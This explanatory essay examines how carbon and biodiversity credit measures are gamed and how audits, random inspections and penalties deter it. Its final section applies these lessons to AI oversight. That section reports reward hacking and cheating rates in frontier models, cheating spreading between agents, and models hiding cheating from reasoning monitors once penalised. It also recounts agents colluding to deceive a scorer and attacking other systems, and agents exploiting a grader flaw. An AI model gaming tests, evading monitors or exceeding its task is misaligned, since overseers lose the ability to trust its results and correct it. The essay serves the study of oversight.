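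A change of season between surveys can also create an apparent gain. If 30 bird species live on a site throughout a project, the recorders might pick up 15 of them in a baseline survey in August, when few birds sing, and 27 in a follow-up in May. The report would show an 80% increase even though the same species were there all along. Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, guards against this problem in newt surveys by accepting only DNA samples taken between mid-April and the end of June.

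A camera moved from dense undergrowth to a nearby path will also usually record more mammals, because many of them walk along trails. Projects can make such changes without stating anything false, and an auditor who received only the list of species could not detect them. The auditor needs the coordinates, dates, running times and settings of every device, including the confidence level at which the model counts a detection.

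Tampering with species evidence has some precedent outside credit markets. In 1999 and 2000, government biologists surveying lynx in the United States sent a DNA laboratory hair from captive animals and labelled it as coming from the survey area. They said they were testing the laboratory, and prosecutors brought no charges. The case shows how easily someone can attach a false location to a real sample.

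| Manipulation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Labelling samples with a false location | Documented in the lynx survey |
| Putting food or scent in front of a camera | Demonstrated: researchers do it openly to attract animals |
| Playing bird calls near a recorder | Demonstrated: surveyors use playback to make birds answer |
| Altering a file to fool the model | Demonstrated in laboratories on image and speech models |
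| Adding DNA to a pond or a sample | Conceivable; accidental contamination is a known problem |

As with soil carbon, a second type of sensor helps only if the manipulation affects it differently. Food placed near a camera attracts real animals, which also make noise and leave DNA, so cameras, audio recorders and DNA sampling could all give the same misleading result. Placing cameras at random positions that the developer learns only on the day would help more.

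### A voluntary credit built from several measures

The Wallacea Trust, a British conservation charity, has published a method for voluntary biodiversity credits that can use data of this kind. A project chooses at least five measures suited to its ecosystem, such as vegetation structure and the variety of birds, bats or insects. One credit represents a 1% improvement, or an avoided 1% loss, in the median of those measures on one hectare. For restoration projects, the first survey of the site is the baseline.

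If five measures rise by 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%, the median is 20%, which earns 20 credits per hectare. The median is a good choice because inflating the 100% result to 300% would earn no extra credits. But the developer could double the credits by replacing the weakest measure with one that rose by 60%, which would raise the median to 40%. The method therefore depends on the developer committing to the measures, and to how and when it will survey them, before seeing any results.

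A first survey is also an unreliable baseline. If it takes place during a drought, insects and birds may recover when the rain returns, whatever the project does. The remedy, as with carbon, is a matched baseline, with the same type of device recording on the project land and the comparison land on the same dates. This costs more than a habitat score and requires access to land the developer doesn't manage, but it would cancel much of the error from the season and the model if both affect the two sites equally.

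## Designing audits, penalties and payments that deter gaming

Someone has to enforce matched baselines, survey plans fixed in advance and random camera placement. In carbon markets, that is usually an auditor whom the developer picks and pays, so anyone designing a check must first decide how to choose the auditor. They must then decide what to inspect, how much to tell developers, when to issue credits and who pays if the credits turn out to be worthless.

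### Who picks and pays the auditor

Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese identified the auditors of 95 Verra projects with known over-crediting. Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 21 of just over 30 auditors had assessed at least one of these projects. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) blame the system more than individual firms. Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors did most of the problematic validations, and that the 95 projects were under 4% of those it had validated.

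The number of auditors is weaker evidence than it sounds. An auditor that took 27 of Verra's 2,485 registered projects at random would have had a 65% chance of getting at least one of the 95 bad ones. The number does show that the bad projects weren't confined to one or two careless firms, and Coglianese claims no more than that in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*.

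Laboratory experiments are better evidence of bias. Giles describes one in which auditors favoured the seller in an invented deal after only imagining that they worked for the seller. In another, researchers made auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, and the bias got worse. Such a bias could affect a carbon audit at many points, since a single audit can involve over 100 judgments, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). If ten of those judgments each make a number 5% too high in the client's favour, and the numbers are multiplied together, the result is 63% too high.

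A developer can fund an audit without choosing the auditor. Verra already picks the firms that make its deforestation risk maps and pays them from a fee on developers (CarbonFYI, *Carbon Market News*, 2026). It defends the present arrangement for audits by pointing out that the party seeking certification pays in almost every industry, and asks who else would, but this doesn't explain why developers should also choose the auditor. Verra also argues that projects differ too much for anyone to standardise audit costs in advance. That is a reasonable objection to a single flat fee, but the registry could negotiate the price itself or ask auditors to bid.

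### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a different arrangement comes from industrial pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and measure the plants' air and water pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants.

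| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a central fund |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |

A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the usual system were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked the readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The rules barred the colleges from auditing plants of this kind, so they were not competing for this work.

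Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants audited under the usual system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining it.

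Plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so the others had less reason to clean up. This result is less certain than the one about false reports because it depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think the readings were real.

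Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Re-checks do little while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. The researchers put the full cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

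### What carries over to carbon credits

Random assignment and re-checks, as in the Gujarat reforms, should work for the parts of a carbon audit that a second team can repeat. The team can measure the same tree trunk, visit the same rice field or light the same stove, just as it can put a probe in the same chimney. But nobody can re-check a counterfactual this way, and even an independent auditor would have to pass an inflated baseline if the rules allowed it. The reforms would therefore help most where the developer no longer controls the baseline, for instance because the registry measures it afterwards on matched land.

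Gujarat's regulator also had the power to close plants and no financial interest in clean reports. A carbon registry can suspend an auditor, but it earns a fee on every credit. For this reason, Giles doubts that registries will ever police auditors strictly. She adds that an auditor who rejected most of a project's credits would probably never find another client. Random assignment would mean auditors no longer had to please clients to get work, but registries would still earn more when more credits were approved, so a body with no income from credits would be a better choice to run the pool.

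The pool of auditors could also be too small. Verra's thirty or so auditors cover everything from cookstoves to forests, and perhaps only a handful could judge a peatland project. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a period longer than their two-year study.

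Campaigners have asked for changes like Gujarat's. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls for choosing auditors at random from a qualified pool, publishing failed audits, and sanctioning auditors who repeatedly approve over-credited projects. The rating agency Renoster has also proposed choosing auditors at random from a pool, along with a global fund to pay them and bonuses for finding inflated claims.

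The market's own reforms have been milder. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the Integrity Council (ICVCM) convened a working group that included auditors, developers and registries. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) recommends clearer rules on fees, conflicts of interest and repeat engagements, and standard reporting on auditors' performance. It notes only that "some participants" thought other ways of contracting and paying auditors could help. One registry, Puro, has added provisions for reporting poor auditing, according to ICVCM's *Summary of Program Changes* (2026).

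Verra began scoring auditors in 2024 and has published results for project reviews that closed in 2025. It says the results will help developers make an informed choice of auditor, so developers still choose who audits them. A developer could use the scores to find a careful auditor, or to find one whose reports pass Verra's review most easily. None of these changes tests random assignment of auditors. SOMO's *The carbon offset industry on trial* (October 2026) still described auditors as typically paid by developers.

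### How many places to inspect

Suppose that 5% of a project's parcels are false, perhaps because nobody planted the trees. A parcel drawn at random has a 95% chance of being genuine, so n random inspections have a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing every false one. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 inspections. This number hardly depends on whether the project has 1,000 parcels or 100,000.

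| Share of parcels that are false | Random inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the developer knows which 59 parcels the auditor will visit, it can make sure those are genuine, and the auditor will find nothing wrong however many other parcels are false. Making only some of the visits random doesn't help much. With 47 visits to known parcels and 12 to random ones, the chance of finding a false parcel is only 46%. The auditor also has to recognise a false parcel on arrival. If it recognises only half of the false parcels it visits, it needs 119 random visits to have the same chance of finding one as 59 visits with perfect recognition.

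The developer should have to submit its records for every parcel before anyone draws the sample, and inspectors should arrive before it has time to fix anything. Even in Gujarat, only the re-checks were unannounced. Auditors arranged their own visits in advance, so a plant could have run its cleaning equipment just for the day. Parcels also differ in size, and 5% of them might earn half the credits. Choosing parcels with a probability proportional to their claimed credits accounts for this, because the 59 inspections then have a 95% chance of finding a problem if 5% of the credits are false.

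A registry can also collect some measurements that never affect anyone's payment. Duflo and colleagues did this when they re-checked plants under the usual audit system. They didn't share the results with the regulator or use them to set auditors' pay, so nobody had a reason to distort them. A registry could do the same with randomly chosen forest plots, to check whether the maps it uses to set payments still track the carbon in the trees. It would have to pay for two sets of measurements, and if it used the second set to punish projects, developers would have a reason to game that one too. The same plots could serve every project in a country, which would spread the cost.

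### How much to tell developers

Public documents let researchers discover the inflated baselines in tropical projects and the misleading regional averages in California, but they also show developers which figures are worth inflating. A registry could partly resolve this conflict by publishing its formulas, penalties and inspection rate, keeping the places and dates of inspections secret until the inspectors arrive, and releasing the results afterwards. In Gujarat, everyone similarly knew that each of an auditor's readings had a 20% chance of being re-checked, but not which readings would be.

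Hiding the formula itself is riskier, because consultants with many clients can work out roughly what it rewards, while outsiders can't check it for mistakes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) proposes publishing the formula and designing it on the assumption that people will try to game it.

In their method, a score adds up several inputs, each multiplied by a weight w. Raising an input artificially by an amount m costs a person ½cm², where c is large for inputs that are hard to fake. The person gains w × m from the higher score, so the most profitable amount of manipulation, and the resulting inflation of the score, are

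m = w ÷ c, inflation = w² ÷ c

With a weight of 2, an input that is hard to manipulate (c = 20) inflates the score by 0.2, while an easy one (c = 1) inflates it by 4. Halving the weight on the easy input cuts its inflation to 1. Inflation does damage when it differs between people, because those who find manipulation easy overtake equally deserving people who don't. If everyone inflated their scores equally, the designer could subtract the excess.

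Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that will fit best after people have reacted to them, rather than the weights that fit best before anyone reacts, as in an ordinary model. They call this approach strategy-robust. To use it, they need to know how hard each input is to manipulate and how much that difficulty varies between people.

They tested the idea in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, first without any incentive and then with randomly chosen payments for changing one habit, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. From the responses, they estimated that outgoing calls were about 17 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so an ordinary model of income gave weight to both. The robust model kept most of the weight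 on calls but cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters.

Finally, they offered people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones as, for example, a high earner would. Only some of these people saw the formula. The table shows the typical prediction error in dollars, averaged over three traits (income, intelligence and phone activity).

| Model | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
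|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing the formula made the ordinary model 23% less accurate. Replacing a hidden ordinary model with a published robust one raised the error by only 8%. The exact figures are uncertain because the average payout was only about $3, phone use explained just 2% of the variation in income, and the results with the formula shown come from fewer than 500 weekly observations.

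Many companies keep their formulas secret and retrain them as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an idealised version of this approach, with settings chosen to show how it can fail. The ordinary model's average squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded. Three rounds of retraining reduced it to 4.4, and a thousand rounds to 1.96, while the robust model's error was 1.94 from the start. Verra updates its baselines every four to six years, so three rounds would take it more than a decade.

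To use the method, a registry could pay a few landowners to raise their scores without growing any trees, and see which inputs they changed. It might also ask experts to estimate manipulation costs. When the researchers surveyed 177 people with varied backgrounds, their guesses correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs, though the guesses were too low.

The method is harder to apply to forests than to phones because it assumes that changing an input doesn't change the true outcome. One way to make land look greener is to grow trees on it, which is what the registry wants. If the registry gave greenness less weight because it was easy to fake, it would also pay less for real growth. No choice of weights would stop owners from enrolling forest they never intended to cut.

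### When to issue the credits

A registry can cancel credits it still holds far more easily than credits a company has already used, but some credits are now being issued faster. Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first carbon credits under DMRV pilot for high-frequency issuances* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Verra approved its first credits under a digital monitoring pilot that allows monthly issuance. Frequent payments help developers cover wages, and they can still leave time for re-checks, which usually took place within a couple of weeks in Gujarat. But some problems, such as young trees dying in a drought, take years to show up.

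The registry could release most of the credits immediately and hold the rest until an independent re-check. For example, an honest project might spend $3.00 per credit and sell each one for $3.50.

| Rule | Value per credit to an honest developer | Does the honest project continue? |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | $3.50 | Yes |
| Permanent 30% discount | $2.45 | No |
| 30% held back for two years, with money costing 15% a year | $3.24 | Yes |

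A sham project that costs 10 cents per credit would easily remain profitable after the discount, so the discount backfires in the same way as the blanket deduction for adverse selection. Withholding 30% of the credits until a re-check costs honest developers much less, because they eventually receive those credits, while a sham project loses them if the re-check exposes it. The sham project would still keep the money from the other 70%, so the registry also needs a penalty.

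### Who pays when the credits fail

A developer who cares only about money will be deterred if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

where the penalty includes everything the developer loses when caught, including the gain itself. Suppose that false parcels make up 5% of a project and earn the developer $10,000. The table combines this condition with the inspection arithmetic. Its last column shows what happens if the developer has only $15,000 to lose.

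| Random inspections | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter | Expected loss if the developer has only $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $200,000 | $750 |
| 5 | 23% | $44,200 | $3,390 |
| 14 | 51% | $19,500 | $7,690 |
| 59 | 95% | $10,500 | $14,270 |

A large fine can make up for few inspections only if the developer can pay it. A $200,000 fine deters this developer no more than a $15,000 one, because it can't pay more than $15,000. With 14 inspections, it still expects to gain more than $2,000 by cheating. Removing that gain would take at least 22 inspections. If each cost $500, the registry would spend at least $11,000, which is more than the $10,000 at stake.

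This is a common situation, because a company set up to run one project may have little left after selling the credits and spending the money. The developers of the rejected Chinese rice projects, for example, left most of their debt unpaid. A registry is better off taking security beforehand, as a deposit or held-back credits. The security can't be too large, though, because honest developers can lose it by mistake, as with the deposit for soil carbon.

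Other parties could share the liability, but none is eager to. According to reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*, the auditors' trade association says that auditors check conformity with the rules and that the registry is responsible for issuing credits. Verra also says the auditor's job is to determine whether a project followed the rules, though Giles and Coglianese quote it elsewhere as saying that auditors ensure a project's climate impact is real. Under the association's account and Verra's first description, a buyer whose credits followed bad rules has nobody to claim against.

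Auditors could fairly be held liable for facts they could have checked, such as whether a field was a rice paddy. Making them liable for estimates of what would have happened without the project would probably just drive firms out of an already small pool. Smaller penalties would also make sense for honest mistakes. ICVCM's working group recommends scaling responses to the severity of the error, from minor technical errors to serious misstatements. A registry that used such a scale would still need evidence to tell careless auditors from dishonest ones, and repeated re-checks could supply some of it.

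## What these markets show about overseeing AI systems

Companies that train AI models have much the same problem as a registry. They want helpful answers and working code, but they can reward only what they can measure, such as a user's rating or a pass on an automated test. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour nobody wanted. When a model games the measure, scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

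Lessons from carbon markets hold for AI only if measures fail for the same reasons in both fields. A measure can fail for several reasons, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the lessons hold.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link to the goal.

| Form | How the link breaks | A case from the markets |
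|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest lucky errors | Forests admitted for high mapped carbon tend to be those whose carbon the map overstates |
| Extremal | High scores lie in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Greenness tracks biomass in open woodland but barely changes once the canopy closes |
| Causal | Someone intervenes on a thing that accompanies the goal but does not produce it | Australia credited modelled regrowth to owners who cut grazing, while canopy mostly followed the rain |
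| Adversarial | Someone with different aims works on the measure | C-Quest employees allegedly repaired broken stoves in the survey sample |

The forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. The regressional problem is the mildest and affects any imperfect measure. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, higher scores still mean better outcomes on average, and an overseer can correct the scores by shrinking them all by a known fraction, as a registry can with mapped carbon. An overseer can't correct the adversarial form with a fixed fraction, because the size of the error depends on what someone decides to do.

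Even random errors can make a measure harmful to pursue if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. With bell-curve errors, pursuing the measure becomes less useful but does little harm. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest-scoring cases mostly have huge errors, and among those cases a higher score goes with a worse outcome. Over-crediting in tropical forests might be an example, since a few very large issuers account for most of it, although a few very large forests would produce the same pattern.

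### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can pursue a proxy before the true result gets worse. AI companies often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its scores in place of human judgements. Checking those scores against real people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers let a large reward model play the part of the people:

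1. The large "gold" model compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher, producing 100,000 comparisons.
2. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy. They either sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n), or used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards whatever scores well.
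4. The gold model scored the results.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The true reward R fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the benefit of following the proxy, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

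Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.25 and the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and this formula gives the number of samples needed to reach each distance.

| Answers sampled | Distance | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Someone who watched only the proxy would think that 22,000 samples had given three times the benefit of six samples, although the true reward was the same for both. Finding the best stopping point, at α ÷ 2β, requires some measurement of the true reward.

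Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved the true reward. Gao and colleagues also calculated that training a new proxy on fresh judgements several times during optimisation should help. In their formula, this reduces the losses represented by β, which they attribute mostly to extremal effects, but not the regressional losses. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they really want.

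Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then proved a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

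gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p is 1, 300 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. A thousand times more data therefore raises the ceiling by only 44%. The theorem assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, but a curve of this shape also explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments with real language models. It follows that a company with little evidence behind its measure should optimise against it less.

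### How often current models cheat

The models of 2026 can cheat in ways that Gao's could not. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. In these cybersecurity tests, a model had to find a hidden string of characters, and cheating meant breaking a rule or leaving the task's permitted scope. Over 475 runs per model, the rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

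Cheating rates differ much more between models in the tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) cheated on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

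| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models on multi-step work with tools. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark, in which 63% of the successes came from looking up a known solution.

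It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero's survey includes studies that support each answer. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. Rogero does conclude that the cheating has become more sophisticated.

### Cheating that spreads

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to fit their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

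| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The statement about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may copy cheats partly because they treat acceptance as permission, but many also copied rejected cheats, which still show how to pass a test that honest code fails.

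Cheating partly carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference was small (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

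Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so this kind of spread isn't inevitable. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread this way in ordinary use.

It is harder to tell influence from selection outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated communicated through a message board while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer, and some attacked another company's systems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring how to cheat. As with landowners who enrol, a group of agents can behave differently because joining changed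 its members or because a certain kind of member joined.

### Better sensors and missing baselines

A carbon credit is calculated as the difference from a baseline that no one can observe, so no sensor can correct the baseline. Baselines were the source of nearly all the excess credits in the 17 tropical projects for which researchers could separate the sources. The same limit applies wherever someone pays for a difference from an unobserved baseline.

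A closer look does help with most AI scores, because they are not differences of this kind. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Reading the record of each run was enough to correct the score.

The lesson does apply to AI when a company says that a safeguard prevented harm, because that claim depends on how much harm would have occurred without the safeguard. Better records of what happened with it in place won't provide that estimate. But the analogy with forests is loose, since the company can often run the same model in a sealed test with the safeguard turned off.

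### Measures that carry penalties

PRODES, Brazil's official deforestation map, recorded a smaller share of forest loss after 2008, when the government began using it against landowners. Some of that change could have happened without evasion, so AI research offers better evidence that a monitor detects less once it is used to penalise what it finds. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can detect reward hacking. In experiments that both Rogero and Vaid describe, researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning.

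Suppose a company's agents cheat 100 times a month and a monitor catches 90 cases. The company starts penalizing the agents in training when the monitor catches them, after which they cheat 60 times a month and the monitor catches 18. Cheating has fallen by 40%, but the reported figure has fallen by 80% because the monitor now catches only 30% of cases, down from 90%.

Penalties that a model only reads about can also have mixed effects. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form. Earlier models responded less. In 2025 tests by the evaluator METR, cited by Rogero, reward-hacking rates were 70 to 95% under four different instructions, compared with 80% under the original prompt.

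Data from both fields support this lesson, but it is only a tendency, because enforcement in Brazil and warnings to AI models both reduced the behaviour they targeted. An AI company could keep one of its monitors out of training and use it only to check whether the others still work, just as the re-checks in Gujarat were kept separate from anyone's pay.

### Checks that fail together

Two auditors or AI monitors that each miss 10% of cheating will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same cases.

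Song and colleagues prove that even a large number of soil sensors can't detect a manipulation that shifts every reading equally. Their theorem assumes simple numerical readings, so it applies only by analogy to AI monitors that read code or reasoning.

Data on AI systems support the lesson but also show that people can't judge whether two checks are independent by how different they look. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an AI judge, hidden tests and a detector of edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little, although they are a completely different kind of check. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning both depend on the model's own account, so one is a poor backup for the other.

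On the other hand, the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it used the same model as the agents it reviewed. Using the same model did not give the reviewer the same blind spots, at least when its only job was to judge the code. An overseer can test whether a second check is worth having by planting known violations and counting how many the second check catches among those the first one misses.

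### Who pays the checker

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. The carbon market's record is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that Verra's staff had reviewed the 305 audits that failed to catch over-crediting. Verra objects that the critics picked projects they already knew had overstated their credits, which is a fair reason not to treat the number as a failure rate.

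Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the VCM* (2025) adds that C-Quest hired and paid the auditors who failed to report its allegedly falsified data. An independent auditor might also have missed the repaired stoves.

None of the AI studies above varied who paid the evaluator, so this lesson applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is close because human evaluators who want repeat business face the same temptation whether they are checking a forest or a model. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies, as Faisal notes. This doesn't show that its results are biased. A better test would assign evaluators to models at random, have the AI company pay half of them and a common fund pay the rest, and compare their findings.

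### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers have a great advantage over people who study forests because they can repeat an experiment. Vaid could show dozens of agents the same cheat under different labels and measure the effect of the label alone. Nobody can rerun a forest's history from 2010 without the project, which is why disputes about matched controls and hidden threats have gone on for years. AI companies have much less excuse for leaving a causal question unanswered.

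Training also changes a model, whereas a market mostly selects among existing landowners. Someone who never planned to cut any trees can earn credits without learning anything. When a model cheats in training and is rewarded, it becomes more likely to cheat again. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI's o3, as training went on, increasingly favoured what it expected the grader to reward over what people had asked for. Anthropic found in experiments that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Adverse selection doesn't change landowners in this way, so the closest match to a carbon registry in Gao's experiment is best-of-n, which picks from answers that an unchanged model has already produced.

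Fines and prison can deter a project developer, and courts can compel people to hand over records and testify, as the C-Quest prosecution shows. A model has no money to lose, so the law has to target the company that trains or uses it. But the company can inspect and retrain its model, which no registry could do to a landowner.

AI agents can also exploit a weak check much faster. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which a group of agents had honestly solved 37 mathematical problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. With the help of the flaw, the group got the other 34 past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Verra rejected the Chinese rice projects 18 months after suspending them. Because AI agents can work so quickly,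 a check that only reports problems afterwards may come too late, and an overseer needs a way to halt the work automatically.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. A landowner may too, but an inspector can address that by visiting a random site unannounced. Surprise may not help with a model, because the task itself may reveal that it is a test. Models are not always good at this. In one test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was for and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples, according to Forkast. Evaluators can't count on such mistakes continuing, so they need to use tests that closely resemble ordinary work and check the results against what models do in real use.
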